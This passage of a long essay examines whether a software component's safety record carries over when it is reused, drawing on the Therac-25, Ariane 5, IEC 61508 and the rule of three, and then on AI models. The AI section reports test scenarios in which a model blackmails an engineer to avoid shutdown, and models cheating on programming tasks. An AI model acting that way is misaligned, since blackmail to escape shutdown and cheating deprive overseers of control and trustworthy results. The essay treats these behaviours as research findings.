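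Ken Garlington, who wrote flight-control software for fighter aircraft, doubted almost every step of this. In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, Garlington (1997) argues that the engineers might not have written the condition at all, because they thought an overflow was improbable, or might have written it wrongly. In the web version of *Put it in the contract* that he was responding to, the routine's input was already an integer, so the real overflow would have happened before the check. The printed version corrects this, but neither version sets a lower limit, although a large enough negative number would also overflow. Since two experts got the condition wrong even though they knew about the accident, busy engineers could well get it wrong beforehand.

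Garlington also objects to switching checks on for tests and off for flight. The checks take time, so the program that flies would run at a different speed from the one the engineers tested. The difference could hide race conditions like the one at Tyler.

Garlington's most damaging point is that the reviewers needed Ariane 5's trajectory to see that it would break the condition, and the partners had deliberately left the trajectory out. A contract states what a component needs, but somebody must still find out whether the new system provides it. He preferred testing the complete system, which would very likely have exposed this fault without a contract.

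On a web page that collected the debate, Robert Dewar, an advocate of the rival language Ada, objected that no language can force people to do things right. Jézéquel replied there, agreeing that contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary to save the rocket. He wrote that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context.

This is more modest than "probably yes" and much easier to defend. Peter Ladkin reached a similar position in a 1998 review for the University of Bielefeld. He considered the accident a failure of requirements rather than programming, because nobody had carried the old limit over into the requirements for Ariane 5. He still wanted programmers to state such limits explicitly, so that reviewers of a system's safety case (the structured argument that it is safe enough) would have to look at them. He admitted that a reviewer could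 skim past one anyway.

### Reusing the specification instead

Leveson and Weiss go further and question whether engineers should reuse code at all. They argue that, for software that controls machinery, writing the code is a small part of the work, and its cost is insignificant compared with the potential cost of checking that old code is safe in a new system. They propose that engineers instead reuse the specification, adapt it to the new system, and check it before producing new code.

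This works only if the specification explains the design. Leveson and Weiss want it to contain the reasons for each design decision, the assumptions about the operating environment, the original hazard analysis, and links that let an engineer trace a line of code back to the requirement behind it. They describe a company that tried to use aircraft satellite navigation units in spacecraft. The documents gave the equations but rarely explained where they came from. Some design problems that never appeared in flights of minutes or hours could also appear in much longer space flights, and suppliers had left known errors uncorrected because the errors had "no impact" on existing users.

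Knowing the reason for a requirement helps a reader notice what it leaves out. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software mistook a brief false sensor signal, produced as the landing legs unfolded, for contact with the ground. Engineers knew about these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. Leveson cites the accident report's suggestion that the designers or a reviewer might have noticed the omission if they had known what the requirements were meant to guard against.

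Weiss tried the method on SPHERES, a set of small satellites that MIT built for experiments on the International Space Station. In her specification, one hazard is pressure above 4,500 pounds per square inch in the propulsion system, which might cause an explosion. A link leads from the hazard to a rule that each satellite must have a mechanical way to relieve the pressure, and another leads to the design, which has two disks that burst at that pressure. An engineer who wanted to leave out the disks would find the reason for them in the specification. Such a document for the Therac-20 would have made it harder for AECL to remove the protective circuits without asking what they were for.

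Writing the library of specifications and building a simulation took about six person-weeks. Weiss could then add a second satellite and a new control program in less than an hour. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about safety because the same person wrote and reused the specifications, for the same kind of satellite and the same mission, and the satellites had not yet flown. Leveson and Weiss say the idea needs testing in realistic projects. They have somewhat better evidence from TCAS, an aircraft collision-warning system. Its developers had maintained it through several versions since the early 1990s by changing the specification before the code.

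New code can also contain new errors, so testing is still necessary. Keeping the reasons up to date over decades takes discipline. Even the Ariane programme, which Lions praised for its documentation, lost track of an important reason.

Contracts and specifications are also limited to the assumptions people know about. An engineer on the Therac-20 could have recorded that the circuits kept the beam off if something went wrong. But before Borger's discovery, apparently nobody knew that the electron routines relied on those circuits during ordinary editing. A search through possible deviations, like the one by Meira-Góes and colleagues, can find a dependence nobody suspected, but only if the model is detailed enough to include the fault.

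## What a record of safe use proves

Engineers can only write down the assumptions they know about, but years of use can also test the ones they don't, because users put a program through situations its designers never imagined. In *Medical Devices*, Leveson nevertheless calls it naive to assume that heavy use of a program means it will make a new system safer. That assumption was naive for the Therac-25, but there is evidence that reused code tends to have fewer faults.

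### Fewer faults in reused code

Reused code has two advantages over new code. When users run into a fault, developers can correct it for every product that shares the code. A company also has more reason to test a component thoroughly if several products depend on it.

Data from Ericsson fit this explanation. *An Empirical Study of Software Reuse vs. Defect-Density and Stability* (Mohagheghi, Conradi and colleagues, 2004) examined defect reports for a large telecom system. The reused components had fewer defects for their size than the others and changed less between releases. A later review, *Quality, productivity and economic benefits of software reuse* (Mohagheghi and Conradi, 2007), reported that Ericsson's reused components had 44% to 61% of the fault density of the other components.

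The review covers eleven industrial studies published between 1994 and 2005. Five of them found significantly fewer problems with planned reuse. In one Hewlett-Packard product, for example, Lim found a defect density of 0.9 in reused code and 4.1 in new code. Two of the larger studies, by Thomas and colleagues and by Selby, also recorded how much the developers had changed the old code:

| Change to the reused code | Thomas and colleagues: errors for the code's size, compared with new code | Selby: faults per module, compared with new code |
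|---|---|---|
| None | Over 90% fewer | 98% fewer |
| Slight (under 25%) | 59% fewer | 55% fewer |
| Major (25% or more) | No significant difference | Not given, but faults took the most effort to correct |

So the benefit seems to disappear once developers rewrite a large part of a component. Selby's explanation is that they lose the original design. Nobody outside AECL knows how much the company changed the routines it borrowed from the Therac-20, so it's unclear which row of the table those routines belong in.

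None of the eleven studies was an experiment, and Mohagheghi and Conradi warn that companies probably publish their successes more often than their failures. Modules that developers reused unchanged tended to be smaller than the others, which may explain part of Selby's result because he counted faults per module.

At Ericsson, 37% of the faults in reused components were severe, against 27% in the others, because a failure in a shared component could take down the whole service. Even so, the reused components had about 16% to 40% fewer severe faults for their size, based on these percentages and the fault densities.

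Thomas and colleagues found that 22% of the errors in unchanged reused code were difficult to correct, compared with 10% in new code. One likely reason is that earlier users had already found the easy ones. If so, long use removes the faults that show up often and leaves those that earlier users rarely triggered or never noticed.

All this is a good reason to prefer a component with a long history of use and repair, other things being equal. But a hospital can't use that history to estimate how likely the next patient is to get an overdose. One fault was enough to cause the Tyler accidents, and the number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often any of them will do harm.

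### The rule of three

A clean record can still put a limit on how high the failure rate could plausibly be. Suppose a machine has probability p of a dangerous failure in each treatment, and the treatments are independent. The chance of n treatments in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises, so a long clean record is evidence against a large p.

By convention, statisticians draw the line at 5%. They look for the value of p at which a record this clean would happen only one time in 20:

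(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that no patient had died in their series of operations. The paper advised using the rule only for more than 30 cases.

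The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 over two years without a serious accident before the first overdose on 21 March 1986. With n = 500, the rule gives 3/500, so this record was compatible with a machine that would massively overdose one patient in every 167, a rate no hospital would knowingly accept.

Counting treatments instead of patients doesn't lower the limit on each patient's risk. The first victim at Tyler had come for his ninth of about 33 sessions. If patients averaged 20 sessions (an invented figure), the clinic had given 10,000 treatments, and the limit falls to one overdose in about 3,300 treatments. But each patient runs that risk 20 times, so the limit per patient is still one in 167.

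The record across all clinics was longer. According to *Medical Devices*, the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL mistook this reliability for safety. Even 30,000 treatments without an overdose would only have ruled out an overdose rate above one in 10,000. A clinic that gave 30 treatments a day could reach 10,000 in little more than a year.

These calculations also overstate the Therac-25's safety, because the treatments were not independent trials with a fixed p. The fault at Tyler caused harm only if the operator corrected the mode within about 8 seconds, and she had become faster with practice. The risk therefore rose even though nobody had changed the machine, and her early treatments were evidence about the risk with a slower operator.

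Most treatments did not test the faulty code, since they involved no quick correction. Suppose only 60 treatments involved one (again an invented figure). Those are the clinic's only relevant trials, and by the rule, as many as one quick correction in 20 could still cause an overdose.

### Why the conditions of use matter

A system's conditions of use, which engineers call its operational profile, are the mix of inputs, users and surroundings it meets in service. The rule of three applies to future use only if this profile stays the same.

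A coin can land either way on each toss, but a simple program gives the same output every time it gets the same input. Chance comes in only through which inputs arrive. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, accordingly define the probability of failure as the chance that the program gives a wrong output for an input drawn from the mix it meets in service. If f(d) is how often input d turns up, and F is the set of inputs that the program gets wrong, then

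p = the sum of f(d) over every d in F

The code determines F, and the users and surroundings determine f, so a program on its own has no failure rate. With the same code throughout, Borger's Therac-20 in Chicago blew fuses whenever new students arrived and then ran for months without trouble.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future mix of inputs must be identical to the past one, not just similar. They give the example of software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on its maintenance mode. The supplier's records leave out maintenance sessions because they seem irrelevant to ordinary use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will keep failing, even though the customer's inputs match the old record in every other respect.

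"Identical" is stricter than necessary for a modest claim. If a fraction δ of the new inputs comes from situations missing from the old record, and the rest follow the old mix, the failure rate p can rise by at most δ. When δ is one in 10,000, that rise hardly matters if the requirement is fewer than one failure in 100, but if the requirement is fewer than one in 10 million, the failure rate could be 1,000 times too high. Safety engineers often need rates that low, so Ladkin and Littlewood are right in practice.

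It's also hard to know what belongs in the conditions of use. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who had deliberately tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that their software had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Years of operation with GPS available would not have revealed the problem.

The record must also be complete. Counting a single missed failure raises the 95% limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. People did miss failures of the Therac-25. After AECL denied that its machine could have burned the first Yakima patient, the hospital's staff eventually attributed the injury to an unknown cause, so the treatment would have counted as a success at the time.

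Finally, nothing left over from one run should affect the next. At Yakima, the same "set" command was safe on 255 passes and could be lethal on the 256th, because its effect depended on a counter value that earlier passes had left in memory.

### What an interlock hides

The Therac-20's accident record measured how well its software and protective circuits worked together, but AECL carried only the software over to the Therac-25.

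Let q be the probability that a treatment has a fault that would cause an overdose if nothing stopped it. Let m be the probability that the interlock fails to stop such a fault. The probability of an overdose is then q × m with the interlock and q without it.

In an invented example, q is one in 1,000 and m is one in 10,000. With the interlock, the machine overdoses a patient once in 10 million treatments on average. A hospital that gave 20,000 treatments would have a 99.8% chance of seeing no accident. If the manufacturer then sold the same software without the interlock, the next 20,000 treatments would produce about 20 overdoses.

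A much better program would have had almost the same record:

| In 20,000 treatments | q = 1 in 1,000 | q = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no overdose with the interlock | 99.8% | 99.9998% |
| Expected number of times the interlock stops the beam | 20 | 0.02 |
| Expected overdoses without the interlock | 20 | 0.02 |

The first row hardly differs between the two programs, so an accident-free record is almost no help in telling them apart. The rule of three leads to the same result. It limits q × m to 3/20,000, and dividing by m gives a limit on q of 1.5. The record therefore doesn't limit q at all, since no probability can exceed 1.

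The hospital could have measured q by counting how often the interlock stopped the beam. Twenty stops in 20,000 treatments would put q at about one in 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.5 in 1,000. That estimate would be far better than any number of accident-free years could give, and the hospital could have used it to predict the harm from removing the interlock.

According to Ladkin and Littlewood, any statistical claim about software requires people to observe and record masked failures too. Counting the stops is not enough, because someone has to work out why each one happened. In Chicago, the fuses blew for years before Borger connected them to the program.

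### The figures AECL relied on

In its safety analysis of March 1983, AECL calculated the Therac-25's risks using a fault tree rather than counts like these. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. If an accident requires two events, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, which is correct only if the events are independent.

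Besides leaving out software errors, AECL assumed that programs do not wear out and that computers make mistakes only because of faulty parts or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. It was right that programs do not wear out, but the accidents at Tyler happened while the computer was working properly and running its program as written.

The tree nevertheless included "Computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of 10⁻¹¹, and "Computer selects wrong mode", with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. AECL justified neither number. Leveson infers in *Medical Devices* that they covered only hardware failures. If the wrong-mode figure meant a four-in-a-billion chance per treatment, AECL would have needed 750 million treatments without that error to support it from experience at 95% confidence.

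According to Leveson, later analyses did include software, but only superficially, because they assumed that all software errors were equally likely.

AECL's claim that its new switch arrangement had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude" (100,000 times) is just as hard to support. Leveson can only guess where the number came from. Such a switch typically fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, and AECL may have multiplied that by the probabilities for the other interlocks. The result would then hold only if those failures were independent and if a switch had caused the Hamilton accident, which AECL never established.

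AECL also appealed to experience, saying that the hardware and software had been "tested and exercised separately or together over many years". The only figure available was the quality assurance manager's 2,700 hours of use. Even if all those hours had passed without a dangerous failure, the rule of three would have excluded only rates above one such failure per 900 hours.

People in the field clearly trusted the record of earlier accelerators, although Leveson and Turner quote no document in which AECL expressly argued that the Therac-25 was safe because the Therac-20 had been. A medical physicist whom Leveson quotes wrote after the accidents that the industry had become complacent and had perhaps "been spoiled by this success". That success came largely from machines with traditional interlocks, so the record reflected q × m. The Tyler operator had learned in her training that the Therac-25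 had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

### When standards accept "proven in use"

Safety engineers have since written rules for when a record of past use counts as evidence of safety. The main ones are in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as opening a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats. Under the standard, a company can sometimes use software that wasn't developed to its requirements if the company can show that the software is "proven in use".

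Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls reviewing a claim based on a record of safe use for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission between 2008 and 2010. A company and its partner wanted to use their software in new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. One installation running non-stop for 45 years would have accumulated about 394,000 hours, enough to rule out only failure rates above about one in 130,000 hours. The company would need many installations, all with similar conditions of use, to rule out much lower rates.

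In the standard's first edition, IEC (2000) set these conditions for trusting a software module on its record:

- Its specification has not changed.
- It has at least a year of service, in systems with different applications.
- All the experience relates to a known "demand profile", meaning known conditions of use.
- It has had no safety-related failures.
- It has run often enough. To show that other failures happen less than once in 100 runs, with 95% confidence, takes 300 runs. To show less than once in 100,000 with 99.9% confidence takes 690,000.

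The first of these run counts comes from the rule of three, and the other comes from the same formula with 6.9 instead of 3. The company must also document the exact versions, the users, and how it detected and recorded failures. Even then, the IEC expected such a record to be enough by itself "only in rare cases".

IEC also gave an example that bears on interlocks. Suppose a program includes a routine that checks for broken hardware, and no hardware breaks during the whole period. Nobody can call the routine proven, even if it has run for years, because it has never had a fault to detect. Similarly, years of safe use don't prove that an interlock works if it has never had to stop a beam.

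The Therac-20's electron routines could have met some of these conditions. They had been in service for more than a year, and if AECL copied them exactly, their specification may not have changed. But AECL's quality assurance manager did not know the routines had been reused, so the company could hardly have documented their history. It would also have had to address the standard's note that a failure can be harmless in one context and critical in another. The comparison is a little unfair because AECL designed its machine long before the standard existed.

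Under IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a company may claim that existing software is proven in use only for the two lowest of the standard's four safety integrity levels. These levels set how reliable a safety function must be. For a function that works continuously, the lowest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the highest fewer than one in 100 million. Ladkin and Littlewood calculate that showing this with 95% confidence takes 300,000 failure-free hours for the lowest level, or about 34 years of continuous operation, and 300 million hours for the highest, or about 34,000 years.

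The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), a short guide from an industry group, lists minimum requirements that include records of every revision to a device's built-in software and evidence that the new application is "clearly comparable". Omron, which makes industrial controls, tells customers that a proven-in-use claim also needs analysis and testing if the earlier conditions of use differed in any way.

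Companies do not always follow these rules. Ladkin and Littlewood heard from assessors that a fair number of developers just want to "put in the numbers" from their operating logs. In one scenario they describe, an operating system has run for about 100 million hours without failure, more than three times what the arithmetic requires for the second-highest level. They still reject the claim, because an operating system receives a long stream of inputs between start-up and shutdown, and that exact stream will almost certainly never recur, so nobody could show that future use will match the past.

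They partly blame the standard, whose statistical annex they call sparse and sometimes misleading. IEC (2026) has revised that annex for the third edition, adding explanations and examples. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, and the new edition should appear in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page.

### Reasoning from the worst case

The rule of three uses only the record. Engineers usually know more than that. They may have inspected the code or proved parts of it correct, and ignoring this would be wasteful.

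Bayesian statistics can include it. The assessor states how probable each possible value of p is (the prior), then uses the record to update these probabilities. Few people can justify a probability for every value, though, and with a short record the answer depends heavily on the prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how Strigini and Povyakalo used this approach in 2013 to find the smallest probability that a system's next m runs will succeed, given that its last n did.

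A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no faults, and has no idea how bad it is otherwise. (These numbers are invented too.) Call the 90% θ. If a faulty program fails with probability p per run, then after n clean runs the chance that the next m are also clean is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The assessor then looks for the p that makes this as small as possible. A very large p would already have caused failures in the record, and a very small one is unlikely to do harm in the next m runs, so the worst value lies in between. With no record, the assessor can promise only a 90% chance that the next 500 runs will be clean. After 500 clean runs, this rises to 97.4%, with the worst p at about one in 700. After 5,000 clean runs, it is 99.6%.

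The record is thus quite useful here, but the calculation still treats runs as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let assessors include their doubts about that assumption. In their example of a nuclear power plant's protection system, they find that assuming independence can make the results "extremely optimistic". Software with too high a failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long series of tests if the tests resemble one another. The treatments at Tyler may have resembled one another in this way as long as the same operator was typing slowly.

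In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) works out further worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure. His model gives every run the same failure probability, so it does not cover a change in the conditions of use.

When the conditions change, the record loses most of its value in the simplified calculation. In the worst case, the program has a fault that almost never caused a failure in the old conditions but causes one immediately in the new ones. The clean runs are no evidence against such a fault, so the assessor is back at 90%, whether there were 500 clean runs or 5,000. Only the initial confidence that the program has no faults still counts, because a program without faults works under any mix of inputs.

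Even this depends on what "no faults" means. The conversion routine did everything Ariane 4 needed. An engineer could have been certain that it had no faults under Ariane 4's requirements, and reusing it on Ariane 5 would still have led to the loss of that rocket.

To keep more of the record's value, an assessor needs to know how the new conditions differ from the old ones. Ladkin and Littlewood cite a 2002 paper by Peter Bishop on adjusting worst-case limits for a new operational profile. They also cite a 2013 paper in which he calculates an upper limit on the expected number of accidents, accounting for outside protections and the correction of faults after failures. That approach suits a machine like the Therac-20, if someone investigates the blown fuses and corrects the program. It would have given AECL no reason to remove the protective circuits, because the limit depends on them.

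## The argument from the Therac-25 to AI models

The history of the Therac-25 suggests a general argument about reuse, which seems to apply to an AI model as much as to a radiation machine. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A component built up its safety record inside a particular system.
2. Other parts of that system, or its users, were responsible for some of that record.
3. Reusing the component changes those parts or those users.
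4. Nobody checks which of the evidence depended on them.
5. So the record overstates the safety of the new system.

The conclusion also requires that reuse remove or weaken whatever was helping to keep the system safe, as it did when AECL left out the Therac-20's protective circuits. If a change instead makes the system safer, the old record understates its safety. For example, when AECL gave the Therac-25 new interlocks in 1987, the machine became much safer than its accident record. When reuse does weaken a protection, the old record is just as misleading if somebody has checked what it depended on, but that person would know to discount it.

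### How well the Therac-25 supports it

The first premise is hardly in dispute, since every component's safety record comes from some particular setting. The Therac-25 is most useful as evidence for the second premise. The same software fault gave two patients fatal overdoses at Tyler but only blew fuses in Chicago, where the Therac-20 still had its protective circuits. Accident histories rarely offer such a clean comparison, but this one covers only one fault and two of the six accidents.

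The third premise is beyond doubt, since AECL left out interlocks on purpose and the operators became faster at editing.

Good but circumstantial evidence suggests that nobody checked. It consists mainly of what AECL's quality assurance manager did not know and what the 1983 safety analysis left out.

The least clear point is whether AECL itself relied on the older machines' record. Boeing openly relied on an earlier aircraft's record for its 737 MAX airliner. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company added a new subsystem and told regulators that its successful performance in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. That record did not carry over, because the subsystem worked differently in the airliner in important ways, and Boeing did not explain these differences to pilots. After two fatal crashes, the whole fleet was grounded for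 well over a year. Kroll and colleagues blame business pressure for Boeing's neglect of safety work, so Boeing may have cited the tanker's record more for convenience than by honest mistake.

### How much one accident can prove

One counterexample is enough to disprove the rule that software which was safe in one system will be safe in another, but it cannot show how often the rule fails.

Leveson and Turner could write their account because patients had sued and regulators had opened files. When reuse goes well, there are no lawsuits or inquiries. A historian who started from a disaster would find much the same documents whether one in ten manufacturers had a disaster after reusing their control software or only one in 10,000 did.

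Adding more disasters does not solve this problem, because people choose them the same way. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015), for instance, uses both the Therac-25 and Ariane 5 as examples. The industrial studies of reused code include successes, but they count faults instead of accidents.

Leveson and Turner call the Therac-25 "fairly unique" among software accidents because coding errors were involved, whereas most computer-related accidents came from flawed requirements, such as a failure to specify how the software should handle a particular situation. Ariane 5, where the requirements were at fault, is therefore a closer parallel to AI in one respect. An AI model has no line of code that makes it give bad advice, but it can easily meet a situation that its developer never considered.

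Researchers can measure how often safety evidence fails to carry over when an AI model is changed. They can run the same safety tests on many models before and after a change and count how many got worse. Researchers can't get this rate from accident histories, which leave out the changes that caused no harm. The count covers only the harms that the tests measure.

### Four kinds of reuse

Suppose a developer tests a model as a general chat assistant, with a filter that blocks dangerous medical advice, and finds it acceptably safe. A clinic might then use the same model to sort incoming patients, or a company might run it without the filter. Another customer might fine-tune the model on its own records. A year later, the developer might replace the model with a newly trained successor. The original tests bear on these cases in different ways, even though people could describe each one as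 using a model that has passed its safety tests.

| Case | Model weights | What changes | Closest engineering parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| New setting | Same | The users, inputs or task | Ariane 4's software on Ariane 5 |
| Safeguards removed | Same | The protections around the model | The Therac-20's electron routines on the Therac-25 |
| Fine-tuning | Altered by further training | The model itself | Old code that developers have modified |
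| Successor model | New | The model itself, and often its safeguards and uses | A new program from the same company for the same purpose |

In the notation for systems and environments, the original tests support C‖E ⊨ P, which means that the model C, together with everything around it, E, meets the safety requirement P. A new setting or a missing safeguard changes E but not C. Fine-tuning changes C, and a successor model changes C and usually some of E.

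Only moving a model to a new setting or removing its safeguards resembles the reuse of old code. In both cases, the same component is still in the system, but it is unclear how much its safety record depended on the old setting or safeguards. Removing safeguards is particularly close to what AECL did, because a filter can mask a model's dangerous answers just as the Therac-20's circuits masked the fault in its software.

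A fine-tuned model is no longer the model that was tested. The old results may still overstate its safety, but here the reason is that training may have changed the behaviour they measured. The Therac-25 case does not show how much behaviour survives further training, which has to be determined by experiment.

The industrial studies found that slightly modified code kept much of its advantage over new code, but they aren't much of a guide to fine-tuned models either. Editing one routine leaves the text of the others unchanged, while fine-tuning can adjust weights throughout a model. There is no known percentage of change below which the old test results are safe to keep.

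A successor model's weights usually have even less in common with the old model's. But its developer may have used similar data and methods and wanted it to behave in the same way. This is a little like Leveson and Weiss's proposal to reuse the specification instead of the code, and the new product still needs its own tests.

The cases often overlap. A company that downloads a model's weights might fine-tune them, leave out the developer's filter and put the result to a new use in the same week. If the system then fails, it could be hard to tell which change caused it.

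### How models differ from old code

AI models' biggest advantage over the Therac-25 is that people can retest them easily and in bulk. A busy clinic would need about a year to give 10,000 radiation treatments, and each failure would injure someone. A developer can put 10,000 test questions to a model automatically, many at a time, and a failure in a test hurts nobody. If the questions resemble the model's future use and it gives no dangerous answers, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about three in 10,000 on its failure rate. In one set of experiments at OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, researchers compared two versions of a model on 53 evaluations.

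A developer can also switch off the filter and test the model alone before anyone removes the filter for good. Somebody would have had to investigate the blown fuses to learn as much about the Therac-20's software.

So AI developers should find it easier than AECL did to check which evidence depended on the old system, but checking thoroughly is still hard. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) cites the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts, which concludes that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world.

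Tests can also lose their value once developers train models to pass them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. One of Anthropic's tests places a model in a fictional company where it can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on very similar scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with broader methods. The blackmail test alone therefore made Sonnet 4.5 look safer than it was.

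When engineers reuse ordinary software that has a written specification, they can check whether the new system provides what the software requires. AI models usually have no equivalent specification. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) considers large language models the clearest example of software without proper requirements and calls them "unsafe by design".

That is somewhat too harsh now. OpenAI has a written Model Spec, and Anthropic has a "constitution" that describes how Claude should behave. But these documents describe what the developers want, and training does not guarantee that the models will behave that way. Anthropic has suggested one reason why, that examples of good behaviour leave open what a model should learn from them. For instance, if every example shows a model refusing to forge a signature, the model could learn never to forge signatures or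 never to deceive anyone. Both lessons fit the examples, but they lead to different behaviour when someone asks for another kind of deception.

After the accidents, an outside consultant could inspect the part of the Therac-25's program that controlled how the beam spread. A language model has no comparable routine for medical questions that an inspector could read, or that a customer could leave untouched while changing the rest. Kroll and colleagues object to treating the whole model as one component so that fewer parts can interact. They argue that this only packs a vast number of components, inputs and human choices into one place, where they are harder to examine.

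**Open-ended inputs.** Dietterich (2025) contrasts the usual methods of safety engineering and machine learning. Safety engineers start by defining where a system will operate, then divide this into scenarios and analyse the hazards in each. Machine learning developers traditionally gather data from as many sources as they can, often data collected for another purpose. Therac-25 operators filled in a form with a fixed set of fields, and AECL still missed a dangerous sequence of keystrokes. A chatbot user can type anything, so some inputs will always be unlike any in the tests.

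These differences affect different kinds of failure. Tests that take little effort to run are very good at finding failures that are fairly common and that someone thought to look for. To find rare or unexpected failures, engineers would normally turn to specifications and inspection, the methods that work worst on AI models.

### Whether safety belongs to the model or the system

Leveson's view that safety is a property of the system and not the software is clearly right about the Therac's electron routines, which could burn a patient only by way of the beam. She goes further and says that nobody is justified in believing that reused software is "safe or safer". "Safe" would be too strong, but the industrial studies give some support to "safer". She could reply that a low fault count is weak evidence of safety if most accidents come from flawed requirements.

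She also distrusts probabilities of software failure. She argues that engineers who knew enough about a particular flaw to estimate how likely it is to cause an accident would know enough to fix it. That is good advice for ordinary code, but developers of AI models may know quite precisely how often a model misbehaves on a test and still struggle to correct it. Kutasov and colleagues first tried training a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations like those in their tests, and its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

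Dobbe, who applies Leveson's work to AI, argues that a model can be reliable but only a whole system can be safe. He thinks reliability isn't enough for safety and isn't always necessary for it. A highly accurate facial recognition system can do serious harm if a government uses it to persecute people. But an AI weather forecast used in aviation can be wrong without endangering anyone, because pilots get newer measurements and know how to react to sudden changes in the weather.

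The weather forecast also shows why safety records might not carry over. Pilots use newer measurements, which masks the model's errors. Its clean safety record in aviation would therefore be poor evidence for a use without those measurements, such as an automatic system that opens a dam's floodgates based on the forecast alone.

Dobbe concludes that simpler, more specialised models may be the better choice for many safety-critical uses. This makes sense where such a model can do the job, since it is easier to specify what it should do and test whether it does. But he warns that it would be naive to expect system safety methods to apply straightforwardly to AI.

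The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position with a different argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay for their newsletter. They are mainly concerned with misuse. A phishing email, for example, may be an ordinary message that asks someone to open a link. The harmful part is on the linked page, which the model never sees. To be sure of refusing to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as scanners that check incoming mail.

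This argument is convincing about phishing, but it does not make a model's test results worthless in a new setting. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their argument is weaker for accidents, and that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful regardless of what anyone does with it. Testing whether a model refuses to produce such images requires no information about the customer. The result should therefore carry over to new settings better than a judgement that the model's emails are harmless, though someone would still have to check that the model refuses there.

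Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects to their title. Cullen argues that it sometimes makes sense to improve safety by changing the model and sometimes by changing the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. That seems right, but it is about where to make repairs and is compatible with Leveson's view.

A more serious challenge is the evidence that good behaviour can generalise. The electron routines only carried out their instructions and had no general tendency to protect patients in situations the programmers had overlooked. But if a well-trained model has learned to be honest and careful across many kinds of conversation, it may also be honest and careful in situations that nobody tested. Evidence from one setting would then be informative about others, even though safety is a property of the whole system.

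The strongest support comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers more than others. For 5% of the training, they rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic conversations. They compared this model with one that had received the same amount of ordinary training. The model trained on these traits did better on 44 of the 53 evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three.

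In another experiment, the special conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. When the researchers used their original, mixed conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on the evaluations they checked. So the improvement seems to have depended on what was rewarded, not just on the new material.

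Kutasov and colleagues found something similar at Anthropic. They trained a model on conversations in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas, then tested it in situations where the model itself faced a dilemma and could act on its own. The training still worked as well as training on about 28 times as much material that closely resembled the tests.

Both results suggest that old evidence can still be useful in a new setting, but they are weaker evidence that a particular model is safe in a particular new setting. On one test of cheating at impossible programming tasks, the health training raised the model's score from 0.136 to 0.400 (higher is better), a large improvement that still left plenty of cheating. Generalisation also fell short at Anthropic. Nearly all of its safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats, which had been enough for models that people mainly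 used for chatting, but not for a model that could use tools and act by itself.

Much therefore depends on how different a setting is from the training. *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026) argues that sorting situations into those like the training data and those unlike it is too crude, and that researchers should instead ask how much they differ and in what ways. Those answers would help a customer more than a general assurance that good behaviour generalises. But nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how different a chat assistant is from, say, a system that sorts patients.

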